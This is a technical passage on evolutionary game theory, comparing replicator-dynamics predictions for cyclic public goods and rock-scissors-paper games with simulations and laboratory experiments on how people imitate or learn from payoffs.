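The joker game has a stable limit cycle with mutation, so its cycles should survive in finite populations. Requejo, Camacho and colleagues tested this in *Stability and robustness analysis of cooperation cycles driven by destructive agents* (2012), using populations of 100 and 1,000 players and three update rules (copy-if-better, proportional imitation and a Moran process). With N = 5, r = 3, d = 0.4 and a mutation rate of 0.001, cooperators, defectors and jokers kept replacing one another in all six combinations of population size and update rule.

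The time a population spends in each state depends on the update rule. When mutation is very rare, the population spends a third of its time in each homogeneous state under copy-if-better and proportional imitation, because a newcomer with a higher expected payoff always takes over eventually. Under the Moran process, the population consists entirely of cooperators almost half the time if selection is weak (s between 0.005 and 0.05) and about a quarter of the time if it is stronger.

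Proportional imitation makes the jokers' invasion slow. A single joker among 99 defectors has a payoff only about 0.004 higher than theirs, so players rarely copy it. Defectors therefore dominate for longer than under copy-if-better, and at a mutation rate of 0.001 in a population of 100, cooperators never exceed 80%.

Requejo and colleagues find that the population behaves differently in three ranges of mutation rates. Below about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, depending on the rule, it is nearly always homogeneous. From there up to about 10⁻³ to 10⁻², it spends similar amounts of time in homogeneous and mixed states, and the cycles are easy to see. At higher rates, defectors usually dominate and the cycles disappear, which roughly agrees with the critical rate of 0.0095 from the replicator equation.

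### Cooperation on a lattice

On a lattice, players interact with their neighbours and copy them, so cooperators can form clusters in which they mostly meet each other. In 2002, Hauert and colleagues placed players on a square grid, where each player and the eight around them formed a group of nine. Players used proportional imitation but compared themselves only with neighbours.

With σ = 1, cooperators persisted in the compulsory game when r was above about 3.9. In a well-mixed population with groups of nine, they would need r above 9. When players could stay out of the game, cooperators persisted for every r above 2, the value above which a group of cooperators earns more than loners. When r was above about 4.17, loners died out because cooperators did well enough without them.

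Persistence did not always benefit the population. When r was low in the optional game, the average payoff fell below the loner's payoff, so players would have been better off without the public goods game. In a well-mixed population, by contrast, the average payoff over a cycle equals the loner's payoff.

The thresholds depend on group size. In *Dynamical regimes*, a 2005 tutorial, Hauert drew groups of five from the same nine-person neighbourhoods. All three strategies coexisted for r between 2 and 3.01, loners disappeared above 3.01, and defectors also disappeared above 3.68. The worked example uses r = 3, which is just inside the coexistence range. Cooperators spread into areas of loners, defectors follow them, and loners follow the defectors, so waves travel across the grid.

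Huang and colleagues found that the extinction time in rock-scissors-paper on a two-dimensional grid grows exponentially with M, even at g = 0, where a well-mixed population would soon lose one strategy. Strategies are protected from extinction on the grid because different parts of it are at different stages of the cycle.

### A replicator equation for regular graphs

Lattice results usually come from simulations, which cover only the parameters tried. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (Wang, Perc and Szolnoki, 2024) derives an equation for any number of strategies. In a regular graph, every player has the same number of neighbours, k. Each player organises one game with all k neighbours, so each game has N = k + 1 players, and also joins the k games that those neighbours organise.

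The derivation assumes an infinite population and weak selection, which means that payoffs have only a small effect on whom people copy. Strategies then form clusters much faster than their overall shares change. The chance that a neighbour of someone using strategy i also uses i is

(k − 2)x_i/(k − 1) + 1/(k − 1)

With k = 4, a strategy used by 10% of the population makes up 40% of its users' neighbours. If people compare payoffs with a random neighbour under the Fermi rule, the shares change as

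x_i′ = (δ/2) x_i (average payoff of i's users − average payoff of their neighbours)

where δ is the strength of selection. The neighbours' payoff replaces the population average. To use the equation, a modeller averages the game's payoffs over the clustered neighbourhoods, which takes at most n(2n − 1) separate averages for n strategies, or 15 for three.

For the game with only cooperators and defectors, population structure changes only the speed of the dynamics. Cooperators still need r above N. Clustering puts them in groups with higher payoffs, but the neighbours they compare themselves with also benefit from those groups, and the two effects cancel. This is consistent with the lattice results, which use stronger selection. The derivation also assumes there are no triangles, meaning neighbours of one player who are neighbours of each other, whereas a grid with eight neighbours per player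 has many. Under other copying rules, structure can change more than the speed even when selection is weak.

Structure does matter for peer punishment. In a well-mixed population, a rare punisher among defectors pays for many fines, while most defectors never meet a punisher, so defection is stable however large the fine. On a graph, the fined defectors are the punisher's own neighbours, with whom the punisher competes. Defection becomes unstable if the fine β exceeds

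(N/3)[c(1 − r/N) + (N − 1)γ] − γ

For N = 5, r = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.7, the threshold is 4.63. Above it, defectors die out and a mixture of cooperators and punishers remains. But when the fine is below 0.9, fewer starting states lead to cooperation on the graph than in a well-mixed population.

For pool punishers who pay 0.7 into a fund, the corresponding threshold is 2.75. Cooperators who don't contribute to the fund can still replace the punishers, so beyond this threshold defectors, pool punishers and cooperators replace one another in a cycle.

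### A checklist for simulations

A simulation meant to confirm a replicator result should start with the equation's own assumptions and relax them one at a time.

1. **Check the payoffs.** With M = 100 and no loners in the worked example, defectors should earn 0.424 more than cooperators at every mixture. A difference of 0.4 means that the program draws groups with replacement.
2. **Match the copying rule.** Use the same rule as the derivation, including whether people compare single-round or expected payoffs and whom they observe. Convert the equation's time units into revisions per person too.
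3. **Run each pair of strategies alone.** Without mutation, compare the direction and speed of change with the results for the sides of the triangle.
4. **Vary the population size.** Run the full game many times without mutation at M = 100, 1,000 and 10,000. If the mean extinction time grows tenfold at each step, the cycles are neutral. If it grows by a fixed amount, the mixture probably repels. If it soon exceeds any possible run, there is an attractor.
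5. **Vary the starting state.** Repeat the earlier test for a limit cycle, with some runs that start near the mixed equilibrium and others near the edge.
6. **Record any conserved quantity.** Its average drift should shrink in proportion to 1/M. A drift that stays the same in larger populations points to an error or to a copying rule that doesn't conserve the quantity.
7. **Add mutation at several rates.** Compare the lowest rates with the rare-mutation method, if it applies, and the higher ones with the replicator equation plus mutation terms. Report the rate together with M, because M times the rate determines how often new mutants appear.
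8. **Run for long enough.** The loner game's largest orbit in the earlier table takes 83 units of time, or about 230 revisions per person, for one round. A useful run covers many rounds.
9. **Change the structure last.** Start with everyone linked to everyone, then shrink the neighbourhoods. Hauert's lattice procedure approaches the replicator equation as the population and the neighbourhoods grow, so it can be checked against the well-mixed result. Use a large grid, because on a small one cooperators can die out by chance within the first few generations.

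## Comparing the predictions with laboratory experiments

Experiments need to test separately whether the shares of strategies change as the replicator equation predicts and whether people switch strategies by imitating those who earned more. The shares could change as predicted without any imitation, because other ways of learning also favour strategies that earn more.

### The loner game with 280 students

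*Volunteering leads to rock-paper-scissors dynamics in a public goods game* (Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski, 2003) reports the most direct test of the first prediction. In 20 groups of 14, 280 biology students played the loner game for 57 rounds. In each round, a computer drew six students from the group. Each of the six either took €1.25 as a loner or joined the game, and those who joined either paid €1.25 into the pool or paid nothing. The rules matched the model's, with N = 6, r = 3.6 and σ = c, and a lone participant got the loner's payoff. All 14 students saw the six anonymous choices and payoffs on a screen.

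During the first seven rounds, the students saw invented decisions on the screen. Six groups saw mostly loners (79%), eight saw mostly cooperators (61%) and six saw mostly defectors (64%). In round eight, the students' real choices fitted the model, with cooperators most frequent after the staged loners, defectors after the staged cooperators, and loners after the staged defectors. The students had seven rounds to adapt to a display that hardly changed, so the result confirms which strategy each state favours but not how fast a population changes.

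The display was genuine for the remaining 50 rounds. Semmann and colleagues counted how often the most frequent strategy changed from one round to the next, and found significantly more changes in the predicted order than in the reverse order. They also aligned the groups at the first peak of each strategy and averaged the next nine rounds. After a peak of loners, cooperators became the most frequent strategy, then defectors, then loners again. A strategy must decline after its peak, but starting from a peak doesn't determine which of the other two will replace it.

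| | Model | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Loners | at least 42% | 33% |
| Cooperators among participants | 38% | 43% |
| Average payoff of cooperators | €1.25 | €1.32 |
| Average payoff of defectors | €1.25 | €1.46 |

Cooperation made up 30% of all choices in rounds 21 to 35 and 29% in rounds 36 to 50, so contributions didn't collapse as they usually do in compulsory games. However, players in all 20 groups could opt out, so the comparison with compulsory games relies on other researchers' experiments.

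Defectors earned more than cooperators because the number of loners was low. With the observed shares, the earlier payoff formulas predict €1.48 for defectors and €1.33 for cooperators, very close to what they earned, so the payoff model works well. The shares fit the predictions less well. They are closer to the one third each that random choice would produce than to the predicted equilibrium.

### Direction, speed and persistence

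Hauert wrote in 2005 that this experiment had confirmed the periodic oscillations of the loner game. It did confirm their direction, but their speed doesn't fit proportional imitation. With these payoffs, even the shortest cycles of the replicator equation take about 49 revisions per person at the highest possible α. In the averaged data, the lead completed a full cycle within ten rounds, in which each student made about four decisions. Even if all 14 students reconsidered after every round, that cycle is about five times too fast.

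The students may have worked out which strategy would do best next and chosen it. Under this best-reply rule, the mixture is stable and oscillations die down in a large population. With only six decisions per round, chance would keep restarting the oscillations, so a group could keep going through the predicted sequence even if the mixture is stable. Fifty rounds are too few to distinguish these noisy cycles from neutral ones. A better test would run for several hundred rounds and start some groups near the mixture and others near the edge of the state space.

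### Rock-scissors-paper in continuous time

Rock-scissors-paper makes it easier to vary the predicted stability. *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2013) compared two versions with the same mixed equilibrium. In the unstable version, a loss lowers the payoff, relative to a tie, by five times as much as a win raises it. In the stable version, the reverse is true. By the product test, the replicator equation predicts that cycles in the unstable version grow towards the edge of the triangle, whereas best-reply dynamics predict a limit cycle inside it.

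In each three-minute period, eight people played against the average choice of the whole population. A coloured map showed what every possible choice would earn at that moment. In some periods, people could change their choice at any time, and the change took effect immediately or gradually. In others, everyone chose simultaneously every nine seconds.

To measure rotation, Cason and colleagues drew a line from the equilibrium to the edge of the triangle and counted how often the population crossed it in each direction. Their index is the difference between the two counts divided by the total number of crossings, so it is 1 if every crossing is in the predicted direction and near 0 if there is no consistent direction. They measured amplitude as the average squared distance from the equilibrium.

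| How choices changed | Rotation, unstable | Rotation, stable | Amplitude, unstable | Amplitude, stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually, at any time | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.044 | 0.014 |
| Immediately, at any time | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.112 | 0.039 |
| Every nine seconds, mixtures allowed | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.089 | 0.048 |
| Every nine seconds, one strategy only | 0.68 | −0.04 | 0.129 | 0.093 |

When the experimenters reversed which strategy beats which, the population rotated the other way. The swings were always larger in the unstable game than in the stable one, as predicted, but they stayed below the 0.187 of the best-reply limit cycle and never approached the edge of the state space. In the stable game, the swings shrank over time without disappearing.

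Cason and colleagues conclude that best reply with occasional errors fits better than the replicator equation. That is plausible for their setting, but participants could see on the map what each option would earn, so they had no reason to imitate anyone. The cycles' small amplitude is also weaker evidence against the replicator equation than it seems, because adding mutation to an unstable rock-scissors-paper game produces a limit cycle inside the triangle too.

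### Do cycles need continuous time?

The original analysis found no significant rotation in the two stable games with simultaneous choices. *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"* (2013) reports two mathematical mistakes in the counting method and, after correcting them, finds significant cycles in all the simultaneous treatments.

A longer experiment supports the comment's conclusion. In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) had 60 groups of six students play 300 rounds in random pairs. A win paid *a*, a tie paid 1 and a loss paid 0, so the replicator equation predicts that the population approaches an equal mixture of the three strategies if *a* is above 2.

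| Payoff for a win (a) | Replicator prediction for the mixture | Observed cycles per 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Repels | 3.1 |
| 2 | Neutral | 2.7 |
| 4 | Attracts | 3.1 |
| 9 | Attracts | 2.2 |
| 100 | Attracts | 1.8 |

The average rotation was in the predicted direction at every value of a and didn't fade in the second half. In a group of six, chance keeps moving the population away from the stable mixture, and the players' responses turn it in the same direction each time, so lasting rotation doesn't show that the stable mixtures repel the population.

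Individual players usually repeated their choice after a win. When *a* was 2 or more, losers were most likely to switch to the action that would have beaten their opponent, rather than copy the winner. When Wang and colleagues put the measured responses to wins, ties and losses into a model, it predicted between 1.7 and 3.5 cycles per 100 rounds, close to the observed values. So a population can cycle as an imitation model predicts even if its members mostly don't imitate.

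*An experimental investigation of evolutionary dynamics in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Hoffman, Suetens and colleagues, 2015) measured how far populations stray from the mixture. Thirty groups of 12 people played 100 rounds, with a set to 1.1, 2 or 4, and in each round everyone played against all the others in their group. The distance from the mixture was the number of people who would have to switch strategies to leave four playing each one. If everyone chose at random, this distance would average 1.9, and 95% of groups would fall between 1.70 and 2.11. Nine of the ten groups with a = 1.1 were above this range, while 19 of the other 20 were inside it.

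Some groups saw the average payoff after each round, while others saw how many people had chosen each strategy. People who saw the average were 14 percentage points more likely to repeat their choice if they had earned more than the average. This behavior resembles the replicator equation's comparison with P_avg, but these people had no information about which strategy to copy. Hoffman and colleagues reproduce the difference in distance with reinforcement learning, in which people repeat what has worked for them.

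### Learning from one's own payoff

How people learn is part of a long dispute about why contributions decline in public goods games. One explanation is that people are conditional cooperators, who contribute if others do and stop when others contribute less than expected. The other is that many people misunderstand the game at first and gradually learn that contributing costs them money.

Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, separated self-interested learning from conditional cooperation by varying what 616 participants saw after each round. Groups of four stayed together for nine rounds with r = 1.6, and nobody saw what other members earned.

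| Information after each round | Groups | Decline per round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | about 1.0 percentage points |
| Others' contributions | 53 | 1.9 |
| Own payoff | 40 | 3.6 |
| Both | 40 | about 3.4 |

Contributions fell from 49% to 18% of the endowment among people who saw only their own payoff, and from 47% to 29% among those who saw only contributions. Anyone who fully understood the game could have calculated their payoff from the others' contributions, so showing it as well should have made no difference.

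Other results from the experiment suggest that participants were confused. Before the main game, 82% contributed when the other members of their group were computers playing at random, although this benefited nobody. Only 25% knew that the most profitable contribution doesn't depend on what others do.

A replicator curve can fit the decline in the own-payoff groups. If we treat the percentage contributed as the share of cooperators, α = 0.31 reproduces the fall from 49% to 18%, and α can be at most 0.56 in this game. But these participants saw nobody else's choices or earnings, so they cannot have imitated anyone. A good fit to average contributions is therefore very weak evidence of imitation.

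Related experiments give similar results. Burton-Chellew, Nax and West (2015), in *Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games*, compared several behavioural rules and found that trying to raise one's own income explained players' choices best. *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* reports payoff-based learning even when the other players were computers that chose at random, and in groups of 12. Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, extended the argument to 237 published games. According to the summary of their result in *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, people learn to defect more quickly when it is easier to learn that defecting pays best.

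### The case for conditional cooperation

Supporters of conditional cooperation point to experiments in which people state in advance how much they would contribute for each amount that others might contribute, and many choose to match the others. Critics of the confusion experiments have also objected that people may behave differently in games against computers. Burton-Chellew and Guérin answered this objection by leaving the main game unchanged and varying only the feedback.

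The claim that information about others has a negligible effect goes too far. Contributions fell 0.9 points per round faster with this information than with none. The difference isn't significant, but its confidence interval extends to about 2.2 points. That is larger than the 1.7-point difference between the own-payoff groups and the groups that saw only contributions, whose contributions fell more slowly. With 21 groups in the treatment without information, the experiment can't rule out a substantial response to others.

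The two explanations may also overlap. Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020) argue in *The stability of conditional cooperation* that changing beliefs about others cannot explain the whole decline. They found, as Burton-Chellew and Guérin report, that people's willingness to match others weakens with experience.

### When people can see who succeeds

People do sometimes imitate, however. Burton-Chellew's group also ran public goods games in which some participants could see how successful players behaved. Contributions were lowest in this condition, because participants preferred copying successful players, who contributed less, to copying common behaviour. In another experiment, the 489 participants were also more interested in learning about successful behaviour than about common behaviour.

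This supports one assumption of proportional imitation, that people copy successful players. But comparisons within a group always favour defectors, so to test the loner model, an experimenter would have to show people the payoffs of players in other groups.

The effect of copying may also be small. *Social learning strategies and cooperative behaviour* (2021) found that people in two-person games copied those with higher payoffs, but that their general tendency to cooperate mattered much more.

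### How often people switch at random

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, estimated a switching rule directly. They placed students in groups of 16 on a four-by-four grid without edges. Each student played a prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours for 25 rounds and saw what the neighbours did and earned. In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same, which gave 5,760 decisions.

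When all four neighbours had made the same choice as the player, there was nobody different to imitate, yet defectors still switched 25% of the time and cooperators 28%. Across all decisions, the share that were inconsistent with copying the most successful neighbour fell from 38% initially to about 15% by the last round. Since a random choice between two strategies matches imitation half the time, the fitted model implies that 76% of choices were random at first and 30% at the end. Some of these seemingly random choices may have been deliberate attempts to try something else.

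Random switching at close to this rate would eliminate the cycles in the worked example. With 25% random switching, a disturbance would halve in about two revisions per person, while a full cycle takes 51. The limit cycle of the joker game would disappear if people switched at random in more than about one revision in 200. The students in the loner game still rotated among strategies, so they must have responded to payoffs more strongly than proportional imitation allows, switched at random less often, or both.

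Random switching also affects predictions for structured populations. Traulsen and colleagues found no significant difference in cooperation between players with fixed neighbours and players whose neighbours changed every round. In their simulations, random choices broke up the clusters that protect cooperators on a lattice.

The agreement with imitation is also less impressive than it looks. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, analysed the same data and noted that the most successful neighbour was nearly always a defector, so anyone who defected for any reason seemed to be imitating. They kept each player's choices but shuffled the neighbourhoods 10,000 times. Actual players matched their best neighbour only slightly more often than in the shuffled data, although the difference was significant.

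Grujić and colleagues also found that when many neighbours had cooperated, people who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again, while people who had just defected were less likely to start. Simple payoff comparison doesn't predict this pattern. *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) tested several updating rules, and only reinforcement learning reproduced all the experimental results.

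### Comparing a measured rule with proportional imitation

As the derivation showed, a copying rule leads to the replicator equation if the difference between the switching probabilities in the two directions equals α times the payoff difference, with the same α for every pair of strategies. The two probabilities must therefore be equal when the payoffs are equal.

We can apply this test to the rule that Traulsen and colleagues fitted separately for cooperators and defectors. The payoff difference below is the defector's payoff minus the cooperator's.

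| Payoff difference | Cooperator switches | Defector switches | Net flow to defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| −€1.00 | 54% | 66% | −12 points |
| −€0.50 | 60% | 57% | +3 |
| €0 | 66% | 48% | +18 |
| +€0.50 | 72% | 41% | +31 |
| +€1.00 | 77% | 36% | +42 |

The net flow is nearly linear in the payoff difference, as the replicator equation requires, but it reaches zero when defectors earn about €0.60 less than cooperators, not when payoffs are equal. A model of these players would need an extra term for a tendency to defect that doesn't depend on the payoffs they saw. The estimates are rough, and they compare each player with the most successful neighbour who chose differently, not with a random person.

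A cleaner experiment for the loner game could proceed as follows:

1. After each round, show every player the strategy and payoff of one random member of the population, and record both players' payoffs and the next choice.
2. Use meetings between players with the same strategy to estimate random switching. Traulsen and colleagues had only 45 such cases for cooperators, which gave an error of 7 points. An error of 1 point would take about 2,000.
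3. For each pair of strategies, estimate switching in both directions at each payoff difference and subtract. The loner game has three pairs, and a tendency that favours one strategy could show up in only two of them.
4. Estimate the effects of the player's own payoff and the other person's payoff separately. Under proportional imitation they are equal and opposite. If only a player's own payoff matters, check whether the player switches to the strategy on display or to any other.
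5. Shuffle who saw whom, as Grujić and colleagues did, to find out how much apparent imitation arises by chance.
6. Hide other people's payoffs in some groups. *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* recommends varying information in this way to distinguish imitation from rules in which people judge only their own results.
7. Fit the rule to some groups and simulate the others. Treat each group as one observation, because its members influence one another, and compare the direction, period and amplitude of the cycles as well as the average shares.
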